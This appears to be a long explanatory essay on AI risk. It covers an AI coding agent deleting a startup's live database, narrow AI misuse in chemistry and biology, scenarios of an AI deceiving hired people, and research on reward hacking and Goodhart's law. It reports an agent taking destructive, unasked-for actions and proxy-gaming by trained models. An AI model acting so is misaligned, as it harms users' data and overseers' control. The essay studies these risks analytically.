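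An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and the newest usable backup was three months old, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Some rental firms couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

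Railway's system carried out the command without asking anyone to confirm it. The agent's rules were only text in its instructions and couldn't block anything.

These reports rest mainly on Crane's account, and he isn't a neutral witness. He has consulted lawyers, and he blames the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent's much-quoted "confession" is even weaker evidence, because the model generated it after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but that explanation isn't a record of how it chose the command.

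The agent deleted the live data to try to fix a problem, so it acted less blindly than SMARS ever did. I would still call the deletion an error, because it didn't help with the agent's task. Agents that score better by breaking rules are a different problem.

Similar stories have followed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion on a developer's own machine. We can't estimate from such stories how often this happens, because agents that delete nothing don't make the news.

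### What turned the errors into disasters

None of these machines needed a person's approval for each step. That is usually why people install them, and requiring an employee to approve every order from SMARS would have defeated its purpose. But without that approval, a person can only catch an error after the machine has begun to act on it.

Speed then matters relative to how long people take to notice and understand the fault. The staff of PocketOS had no chance to react in nine seconds. Although the Scud was fast, the Patriot's clock had drifted for four days, and the Army had received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. The battery's crew had not been told to restart the system, or after how many hours.

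A person at the controls is a useful check only if they understand what the machine is doing, can stop it, and do so before the damage is permanent. Knight's technicians intervened and made things worse, and the Lion Air pilots fought MCAS without knowing it existed. Of the cases here, the two Lion Air flights come closest to an experiment on this point. The aircraft, software and faulty sensor were the same, and the outcome depended largely on who was in the cockpit and what they worked out. The comparison is imperfect because the first crew had an extra pilot.

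In all four cases, people had extended what a machine did, or what it could reach, without testing the result. This is more informative than saying that the designers hadn't planned for the situation, which is true of almost any accident. The Army kept a mobile anti-aircraft system in one place and used it against Scud missiles. Knight moved a counter in its trading code, and Boeing let MCAS move the tail further. PocketOS's token gave access to far more than the one function it was meant for. Someone could have caught each problem without predicting the exact accident. The SEC notes that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented Knight's accident.

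Finally, nobody could undo the damage, because PocketOS's recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have made the deletion only a nuisance.

These conditions explain how small errors led to serious harm in four cases. Many other machines may meet the same conditions and never hurt anyone, so we can't tell from these cases how likely a disaster is.

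### Are these just engineering failures?

One could object that these are ordinary engineering failures and show nothing about AI, and much of that is right. The Patriot's computer, SMARS and MCAS had no score to raise and pursued no goal. MCAS would have kept pushing the nose down whatever happened to the aircraft, whether or not pushing had worked before. These cases are therefore no evidence for the score reading of the calculator example.

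The remedies are ordinary too: a restart, a second technician, a second sensor, a request for confirmation. People also made many of the important mistakes. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes the House committee's conclusion that the crashes, which killed 346 people, were "not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event".

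MCAS could do only one thing and needed very little intelligence to do it, yet it contributed to 346 deaths, so a stupid system isn't necessarily harmless. The objection that the cause was engineering doesn't set AI apart, because AI systems are also engineered, and companies now connect them to the same kinds of databases and machinery.

Some ordinary remedies are also less reliable for AI agents. Power Peg would have failed the same way every time, so one retest in 2005 could have exposed the fault. An agent chooses its own commands and may choose differently on the next run, much as GPT-5 changed its answer to the car-wash question. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Limits on access don't have this weakness, since a token that couldn't delete the live volume would have protected PocketOS whatever the agent guessed.

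Rearick, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares AI to "a really dumb person" and says the danger lies in giving a stupid actor control on a large scale. One of his readers replied that nothing suggests a dumb AI could gain that much power. The four cases fit both views. The machines were simple and did serious harm, but people had given them all the control they had. The harm extended little beyond that control: two aircraft, a barracks, a broker and its markets, and a small company's data. To do much more damage, a system would need people to give it wider access or supply the skills it lacks, or it would need a strength that lets it do more with its existing access.

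## When one strength is enough

A counterfeiter has to draw a convincing banknote, print it and pass it to a shopkeeper. A machine that draws perfect banknotes but can't work a printing press or hold a conversation will never spend a forged note on its own. But it could be worth a lot of money to someone who can print the notes and pass them to shopkeepers.

By the same argument, one strength can be enough for an AI system to cause serious harm. A harmful plan usually needs several skills, and the system may have only one of them, perhaps at a level no human reaches. But people, tools, other AI systems, or existing arrangements such as factories and delivery services can supply the others. The plan then has every skill it needs, so the system's incompetence at everything else doesn't prevent the harm.

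People disagree mainly about how easily the skills an AI system lacks can come from somewhere else, and how much of the system's skill a person can use. Few would dispute that harmful plans need several skills, or that AI systems are uneven in their abilities.

### A model with three skills

Suppose we score each of the counterfeiter's skills from 0 to 100, and the plan needs at least 80 for drawing, 30 for printing and 30 for passing the notes.

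| Who tries | Drawing | Printing | Passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist machine | 100 | 5 | 5 | Fails at printing and passing |
| Person | 40 | 40 | 40 | Fails at drawing |
| Person with specialist machine | 100 | 40 | 40 | Succeeds |
| Weaker, more balanced machine | 20 | 20 | 5 | Fails at everything |
| Person with balanced machine | 40 | 40 | 40 | Fails at drawing |

Each pair's score for a skill is the higher of its two members' scores. Sotos combines people with "savant" software in the same way. He depicts a pair that does at least as well as a human in every domain and much better in the software's specialty.

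The balanced machine adds nothing because the person is already better than it at all three skills. Adding another person with the same scores, or a thousand of them, wouldn't help either, because a partner helps only by supplying a skill that the others lack.

The two machines' profiles come from Armstrong's post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He added them after Wei Dai's comment about generalists, to show what a world might look like if general intelligence were hard to build. He scored each system on social, spatial and scientific skill, then multiplied the scores to get its power. That gives 2,500 for (100, 5, 5), 2,000 for (20, 20, 5) and 1,000 for (10, 10, 10). If all three systems take the same effort to build, building the specialist yields the most power.

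The person in the table has a power of 64,000 by this measure, far above either machine, but still can't draw a banknote. Multiplying lets a high score make up for a low one, which may be reasonable for measuring overall strength, but a plan fails if nobody involved can do one of its steps.

Armstrong also considered that different kinds of intelligence might combine badly. In his example, putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), whereas taking the better score for each kind would give (100, 100, 5). A commenter under the post was less worried about this problem, arguing that a purely narrow AI gets the general ability it lacks as soon as a person uses it, so AI built only as a tool is not safe.

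Real partnerships presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the person can use a share *s* of the machine's advantage in drawing. The pair's score for drawing is then

40 + *s* × (100 − 40),

which reaches 80 only if *s* is at least two-thirds. Someone who gets half the benefit reaches 70, and the plan fails even though the machine draws perfectly. With a pocket calculator, *s* is close to 1, because almost anyone can press the keys and read the answer. It may be much lower with an AI system that gives long and sometimes mistaken advice, especially for users who can't spot the mistakes.

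### More people who could do it

Trained engravers can draw the banknote without a machine, and a criminal with money can hire them. So the machine makes a difference only where engravers are scarce, expensive or unwilling to help.

Sotos thinks biology is such a field. Expertise with dangerous viruses is scarce, and he expects savant software to spread it by storing what experts know and by narrowing an enormous number of possible designs to a few worth testing. In his formula for the median lifetime of a civilisation, this raises *N*, the number of actors who could end it. If each actor has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median is 231 years with 3,000 actors, 23 years with 30,000, and 3.8 years with 180,000. He takes 180,000 from the number of people who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

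But nobody knows the right probability, and writing five articles doesn't show that a person could cause a catastrophe. Sotos calls this part of his essay speculative, and he also considers that money, rather than knowledge, may be the obstacle. He counts 2,755 people and families who could afford a billion-dollar attack, which would bring the median back up to 251 years. Software that supplies expertise would do little to shorten that time unless it also made the attack cheaper, so how dangerous a savant is depends on whether the skill it supplies was the scarce one.

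Sotos uses savants to argue that superintelligence is the less urgent problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people already exist, and that they could use specialised software to design a plague and their own laboratories to make it. He adds that software with extraordinary skill in biology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to be good at biology too.

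That "must" is too strong. A system could become very good at biology and most other things at about the same time, and recent language models have gained many skills together. But his main point doesn't depend on the order. A person who wants to do harm already has goals, hands and some common sense, so the software doesn't need them.

### The drug designer

It is easy to see how an AI savant could be dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to do harm. In August 2014 Armstrong tried to describe a narrow AI that could kill on a huge scale without human help, an idea he credited partly to the philosopher Toby Ord.

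The AI designs medicines, and its goal is to reduce human mortality 50 years from now. Its knowledge covers only human biology and epidemiology, the study of how disease affects populations. Its designs must also pass the US drug regulator's tests, which its builders have translated into physical requirements. For the first few years, people who take the drug must get somewhat healthier and must not die. Armstrong thought the AI could easily find a drug that meets these requirements and later causes sterility or death, perhaps even among people who never took it. There would then be far fewer deaths in 50 years because far fewer people would be alive.

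The story is similar to the fictional one about a cancer drug with a hidden toxin, but Armstrong is more careful about what the AI knows. The AI can't run a factory, persuade a doctor or plan for human countermeasures. It doesn't have to, because people supply all the missing skills without knowing what they are helping with. The regulator approves the drug, companies make it, doctors prescribe it and patients take it.

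Several commenters objected that Armstrong had given the AI knowledge from outside its domain. To predict how many people will die in 50 years, it has to model the real population, including its size, which has little to do with designing drugs. One commenter doubted that a narrow AI could even understand "mortality", since the line between life and death is blurry. Armstrong answered that for a drug designer, a stopped heart is probably a good enough definition of death.

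The argument continued under *Another type of intelligence explosion*, which Armstrong posted the same day. A commenter there said that people would ask such an AI for a protein that binds to a particular molecule, and wouldn't give it a goal so broad that understanding it takes general intelligence. Armstrong replied that the goal could be expressed in terms of biochemistry, epidemiology and a possibly flawed measure of health. The commenter still thought that the measure of health concealed a lot, and argued that the AI would be dangerous only because it reasoned about the drug's effects on the real population and not on a simulation, which was a general skill. Without that skill, the commenter said, a narrow AI might hurt people like a bulldozer with a brick on the accelerator, but it wouldn't wipe out the species.

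The critics are mostly right on this point. Software that predicts whether a molecule will bind to a protein can't predict what will happen to the world's population over half a century. The drug designer needs at least two great strengths, chemistry and long-range forecasting, and the second would be remarkable by itself.

A commenter raised a weaker objection, supposing that an AI with no understanding of human minds couldn't deceive anyone, so its operators could ask for the full plan, read it and correct the goal. But the operators could be misled without any lie. Armstrong pointed out that the AI might just produce a formula and a list of estimated benefits, without explaining its designs, and nobody would realise that "reduced mortality" meant that everyone was already dead.

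### The question nobody asked

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (John Wentworth, 2020) describes a danger that requires neither a malicious user nor a harmful goal. Someone asks a future language model to design a simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and many people soon have cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in his request prompted it to mention this. Other people eventually discover that the generator can be used this way.

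Wentworth's model knows enough physics to recognise the danger, so it isn't narrow in the way a calculator is, but it has no reason to mention the danger unless the user asks. The user couldn't ask because the physics was too hard for him. Wentworth thinks this will be typical, because the main value of a powerful AI is that it can deal with problems too complicated for people, and those are the problems where people are least likely to know what could go wrong. Publishing a design is also irreversible, so asking the right question a week later doesn't help.

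He compares this to a table saw, which is safe only if its user is careful. That is usually acceptable with a saw, because everyone can see what the blade does. Some saws stop automatically when skin touches the blade. A designer who adds a feature like this has to think of the danger only once, whereas without it every user has to be careful every time.

One commenter thought this proved too little, because no tool is completely safe and accident rates in many fields have fallen for centuries as people learned from their mistakes. Users might therefore remain responsible for some of the safety, at least until advanced AI helps people find something better. Whether that works depends on how fast the risk falls. A 1% chance of disaster every year adds up to about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the total chance never reaches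 2%. But people can learn from their mistakes only if they survive the early ones, and a design that lets anyone build a bomb may not leave them much time to learn.

Another commenter argued that a good design wouldn't be enough to build a weapon. The builder would also need the materials, and would need to hide the work from governments that watch for unusual electricity use. This is a fair objection to the fusion story, and it applies to most schemes that depend on rare or conspicuous equipment. It is weaker against schemes that need only information and an ordinary computer.

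### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Real software already has the one-sided strength described in these stories. Most biological and chemical design tools do nothing but propose molecules or proteins with properties that a researcher asks for, usually to find medicines.

Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* discusses an experiment in which researchers reversed such a tool's aim so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of useful ones. In six hours it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons. Some were known weapons, while others looked like no known weapon and had even higher predicted toxicity.

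This confirms that a narrow system can be very good at a dangerous task, and that switching it from helpful to harmful may take little work. But Asimov Press warns against overreacting, partly because drug design is complicated and has many steps. A list of predictions covers only an early step. Someone would still have to make the molecules and find out which predictions were correct, without the tool's help. A trained chemist with a laboratory might not need much more than the list, but most people could do nothing with it.

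### Novices in a laboratory

Language models might close that gap by teaching people the practical skills they lack. There was some reason to expect this, since in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. But one of the researchers on the laboratory trial that followed writes in METR's post that it was still unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

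*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

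Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff taught them laboratory safety but not how to do the tasks. Each task came with a goal and no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

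| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result, core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual result, growing cells only | 68.8% | 55.3% |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record at predicting events.)

The language models made no significant difference to the main result. More than half of each group managed to grow cells, one of the three core tasks, but very few people managed all three. The trial illustrates the idea that a plan fails at its hardest step. It also suggests that people are bad at guessing which step that will be. Growing cells, a technique people usually learn from a mentor, turned out easier than the researchers expected, while the other two core tasks turned out much harder.

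With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. For the main result, the plausible effect of language models ranges from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

There are also some signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still makes a very large benefit unlikely for people and models like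 these.

The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another core task they often suggested the wrong materials and genetic sequences. Participants with language models first requested materials sooner than the other group, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with language models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

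The results are very different for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the idea that the share *s* is high when the machine's answer is most of the job, and low when the user has to do physical work and notice when it is going wrong.

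So missing skills are harder to supply than the simple model assumes, at least for beginners. In that model, a novice who scores 10 for everything reaches at most (100, 10, 10) with the specialist machine's help, and the plan still fails. The trial didn't test the person at (40, 40, 40), who is already competent at the practical work and lacks one kind of expertise. The result weakens the claim that AI could let *anyone* make a biological weapon, but it provides little evidence about how much AI could help a trained biologist. The trial also left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the task even harder for a beginner.

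The models are also old by now. When the trial started, participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the best available systems. A repeat of the trial with models from late 2026 could turn out differently, especially if participants struggled because of wrong advice rather than a lack of manual skill.

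Even if language models helped much more in the laboratory, the danger might not rise in proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which language models made novices five times as successful. They thought such a result would be accompanied by a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which is still a large increase in risk.

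### Does serious harm need generality?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks an AI system can be dangerous without being good at everything. He launched the International AI Safety Report at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, and Das reports his remarks there in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*. Bengio said it had become meaningless to think of AGI as the moment when AI reaches human level, because we are going to have systems that are "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". If so, dangerous capabilities could already exist while everyone is still waiting for AGI. Bengio called for careful scientific testing to find them.

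Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* takes the same view. It predicts that the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else", if progress stays as uneven as it has been. Its main example is an expert with bad intentions who uses a model with powerful biological skills. An expert is a more plausible partner than the novice in the laboratory trial, because the expert can already do the practical work. But some experts would gain less from the model, since an expert who can do everything needs no help.

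Transformer adds that a toddler with a gun can still be deadly. That comparison is about access, because the toddler has no special strength. A toddler whose only strength was designing guns would need a lot of help from adults to be deadly.

Both statements are about systems that people misuse or put to work. Transformer accepts that "loss of control" is different and does depend on AGI. Loss of control usually means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people in charge and they can't stop it. In terms of the model, nobody would willingly provide the skills such a system lacks, so it would have to reach every threshold by itself or get help by tricking or paying people.

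*Set Sail For Fail?* (Nintil, 2022), by José Luis Ricón, describes how a system might get that help. Ricón wanted scenarios without advanced nanotechnology, superhuman manipulation or rapid self-improvement, so his system relies on speed, memory and planning. In one scenario, it uses a stolen identity to open a company online. It then hires a chief of staff, who never meets the founder and believes him to be a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. To explain how so few people get so much done, the system invents colleagues on the company's internal chat. In another scenario, it posts small tasks with rewards, and the people who do them needn't know their combined purpose.

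These scenarios show how a system without a body could act through people, but they offer only weak support for the danger of *narrow* systems. Ricón says his system needn't be fully general, and might be unable to write poetry or make bagels. But he also asks readers to imagine it doing any mental task that any living person can do, a hundred times faster, and he gives it an openly destructive goal. His essay better supports his conclusion that, without nanotechnology, such a system would need either human cooperation or a large number of general-purpose robots. He doubts that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on the spot.

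But loss of control may require less generality than "AGI" suggests. Armstrong's *Another type of intelligence explosion* is about a narrow AI that suddenly gains some ability in other domains. The specialist machine at (100, 5, 5) could carry out the counterfeiting plan alone if it improved to (100, 30, 30). It would still be worse than the person at two of the three skills, so anyone watching for human-level performance in those two would see no cause for alarm. A commenter on the post suggested regularly giving every AI simple tests in a range of domains, including tests it should fail. For the counterfeiting machine, those tests would have to trigger a warning at 30 for printing and passing notes, well below the person's level.

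## Proxy objectives: how a score comes apart from its purpose

A counterfeiter switches on a machine that draws forged money because he wants the money. If the calculator example is read as being about a score, the gun goes off although nobody wants anyone shot, so the motive has to come from the score, and even an ordinary office score can provide one.

Suppose an employer scores the calculator every hour on the share of questions it answers within a second. Its answers are always correct, but a late answer is useless to the person who asked. A cashier asks 90 short sums an hour, and the calculator answers all of them in time. An engineer asks 10 long ones, and it answers 2 in time.

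| Who is in the room | Questions | Useful answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier and engineer | 100 | 92 | 0.92 |
| Cashier only | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Engineer only | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

Without the engineer, the score rises by 0.08, even though the office gets two fewer useful answers an hour. The cashier is safe because the score would drop to 0.20 without her.

Shooting the engineer raises the score, but it would rise just as much if he resigned or bought his own calculator. A device with many possible actions might find a gentler way to make him leave, and one with a faster chip could answer his long sums in time and score 1.0 without harming anyone. All of these outcomes get the same score, so the score would not discourage the device from firing if that were the only action that removed the engineer, or the first one it happened to try.

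### Repairing the score

The employer could score the calculator by the number of useful answers instead of their share. It would then score 92 with the engineer and 90 without him, so shooting him would lower its score. But every extra question now adds a point, whether or not anybody needs the answer. If the calculator can frighten the cashier into typing 200 sums an hour by swinging the gun towards her, its score rises from 92 to 202.

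Or the employer could keep the share and subtract 10 points, once, if the gun fires. Shooting the engineer gains 0.08 points an hour, so it makes up for the penalty after

10 / 0.08 = 125 hours,

which is just over five days. A penalty of 10,000 would take about 14 years to make up. So a penalty works if it is larger than anything the device could gain before it wears out.

A penalty can also work if the device gives later points less weight. If each hour's points count for a fraction γ of the previous hour's, the total gain from shooting is 0.08 / (1 − γ). When points lose 1% of their value every hour, the gain is 8, so a penalty of 10 is enough. When they lose 0.5%, the gain is 16 and the same penalty is too small.

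A penalty of 0.1 for every hour the engineer is missing always outweighs the 0.08, but the device can then score 1.0 by holding him at his desk and scaring him out of asking anything.

Taking the gun out of the action space prevents shootings and threats at gunpoint however badly the score is chosen, because nothing the calculator does can pull the trigger or turn the barrel. The score is still wrong, and a calculator with a loud buzzer might learn to sound it whenever the engineer sits down, but the buzzer is only a nuisance. Freezing the calculator works too. If the employer reads the score but neither people nor software adjust anything to raise it, the score measures the calculator's performance without shaping its behavior. The drawback is that the calculator never improves.

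An employer who keeps adding penalties to a score may never complete the list. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying a reward to writing a contract, which routinely leaves gaps because covering everything is impossible or too expensive. The paper suggests that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible too, and that AI researchers should design for a permanent gap between what a system optimises and what people value.

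### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The more familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

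Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur whenever a measure is imperfect. If the measure is the goal plus some noise, choosing the highest score also favors noise that raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Similarly, an employer who tests twenty calculators for a week and buys the top scorer has probably bought one that was given easy sums. If quality and luck are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread, a calculator that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better than average, though buying it is still better than picking at random.

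*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions in which the earlier relationship between score and purpose no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their range. If the office calculator's score rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its arithmetic might well have become faster, but a perfect 1.0 might mean that people have stopped asking it long questions.

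*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so breaks the measure's link to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by changing them in the register, without teaching the students anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the best-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the agent raises the measure by changing a factor that was constant or unobserved when the authorities chose the measure. The engineer's presence is that kind of factor. It never varied while the employer was choosing the score, so the employer had no reason to think about it.

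By this description, shooting the engineer is a cobra effect, and the device corresponds to the breeders. A device can arrive at this result without the breeders' cunning, by trying actions at random and keeping the average score for each.

### What the score leaves out

The office score failed because of what it left out, although everything in it was accurate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how much damage an omission can do. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, and a robot maximizes a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one attribute means reducing another.

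Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). The true value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can't exceed 100. The designers include only *A* and *B* in the score, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

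Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and gradually shifts resources to the attributes in its score. (The formulas are Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but the steps are only an illustration.)

| *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
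| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first three rows, the score and the true value rise together, and anyone who checked would conclude that the score was a good proxy. After that they diverge, and as the score rises by its last tenth of a point, the true value falls by almost two points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed score that leaves out something the person values will eventually make that person worse off, with no limit to the loss. The first condition is that the robot keeps pushing the score towards its maximum. The second is that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each extra unit of something is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. The third is that something the score omits can fall far enough to do great damage. In the table, *C* and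 *D* can't fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 14.1.

The calculator only partly fits the theorem. Its score leaves out the engineer's life, and losing that life would be a grave harm. But the theorem assumes that trade-offs to raise the score are always available, whereas the calculator's score stops at 1.0. A device with a fast enough chip can reach 1.0 by doing its calculations, and shooting someone would not raise the score further. I take this to mean that a modest target the system can reach by doing its job is safer than a demand for as much as possible.

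One remedy suggested by the model is to have the robot leave everything the score omits exactly as it was, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. Removing the gun does a little of this, because the calculator can no longer use force to control who is in the room. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Alternatively, people can keep replacing the score with one based on whatever they care about most at the time. This guarantees an improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, people can still change its score, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds would have failed the last condition.

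### Hackable scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could *ever* make things worse. They call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ with

*J*true(π) > *J*true(π′) but *J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′),

where *J* is the total reward a policy earns on average. The office score is hackable, because it puts shooting the engineer (1.0) above leaving him alone (0.92), while the number of useful answers puts them the other way round (90 and 92).

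A proxy that leaves out part of what the owner wants isn't always hackable. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards it for only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one, though it sometimes scores them equally. If she rewards it for only the attic, a clean attic scores 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen together score 0, even though she would rather have the two clean rooms.

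But a small change can remove this safety. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin and clean the attic only if it lands heads. This policy scores 0.5 on average under the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, and it is also worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0 under that proxy but is worth 1 to her. The worse policy now scores higher, so the proxy has become hackable.

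Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can use every random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective rates all policies as equally good. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true objective.

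*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to the result about finite lists and extends the theory to systems that have the right score but a wrong model of the world. For such systems, even a finite list of policies gives no general guarantee. A calculator with the right score could still shoot the engineer if engineers in its training simulation always recovered from being shot.

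These results are about what could happen. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a pair of policies even if no system would find either of them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters if its score undervalues such a solution. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

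Still, the theorem makes it unwise to rely only on wording the objective carefully. Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone using rewards must limit either the policies available to the system or the amount of optimisation. For the calculator with a gun, that means removing the gun or stopping any further optimisation of the device.

### How hard to push

Developers of language models can rarely write down a formula for a good answer. Instead, they collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly, so the rating is a proxy for how good an answer is.

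*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the best-known early study of what happens when a language model is trained against a proxy for human judgment. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people so that they could measure the true quality of the answers. As training against the proxy moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold rating first rose and then declined. They cautioned against extrapolating from this result, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately and later ones might be.

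Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data affects this. Let *M* be the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from. Let *K* be how far training may move the language model from its starting point, measured by how much the probabilities of its answers change. The gain in true quality then grows roughly in proportion to

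√min(log *M*, *K*).

If *K* is well below log *M*, the developers could safely optimize harder against the reward model. If it is well above, more optimization brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Because of the logarithm, extra safety takes an enormous amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

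The formula fitted their experiments very well, with up to 300,000 comparisons in the data. But a large model again stood in for people, so the fit doesn't show how well a reward model captures what people want.

When a model is trained on a proxy, its true quality may rise and then fall, but it can also follow other patterns. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model with a proxy that favoured surface features such as citations and legalese. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists other patterns from earlier research, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

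*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, leads to a similar deterioration when developers optimize too heavily. Repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the deterioration, but each round helps less than the one before.

### When a wrong score is harmless

Many wrong scores do no harm. Wahi's simplest example is a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it works as well as optimising the true objective. A proxy can also be harmless if its serious errors are about outcomes the system can't bring about. For example, the office score can't lead to a shooting if the calculator has no gun, even though the score is just as wrong.

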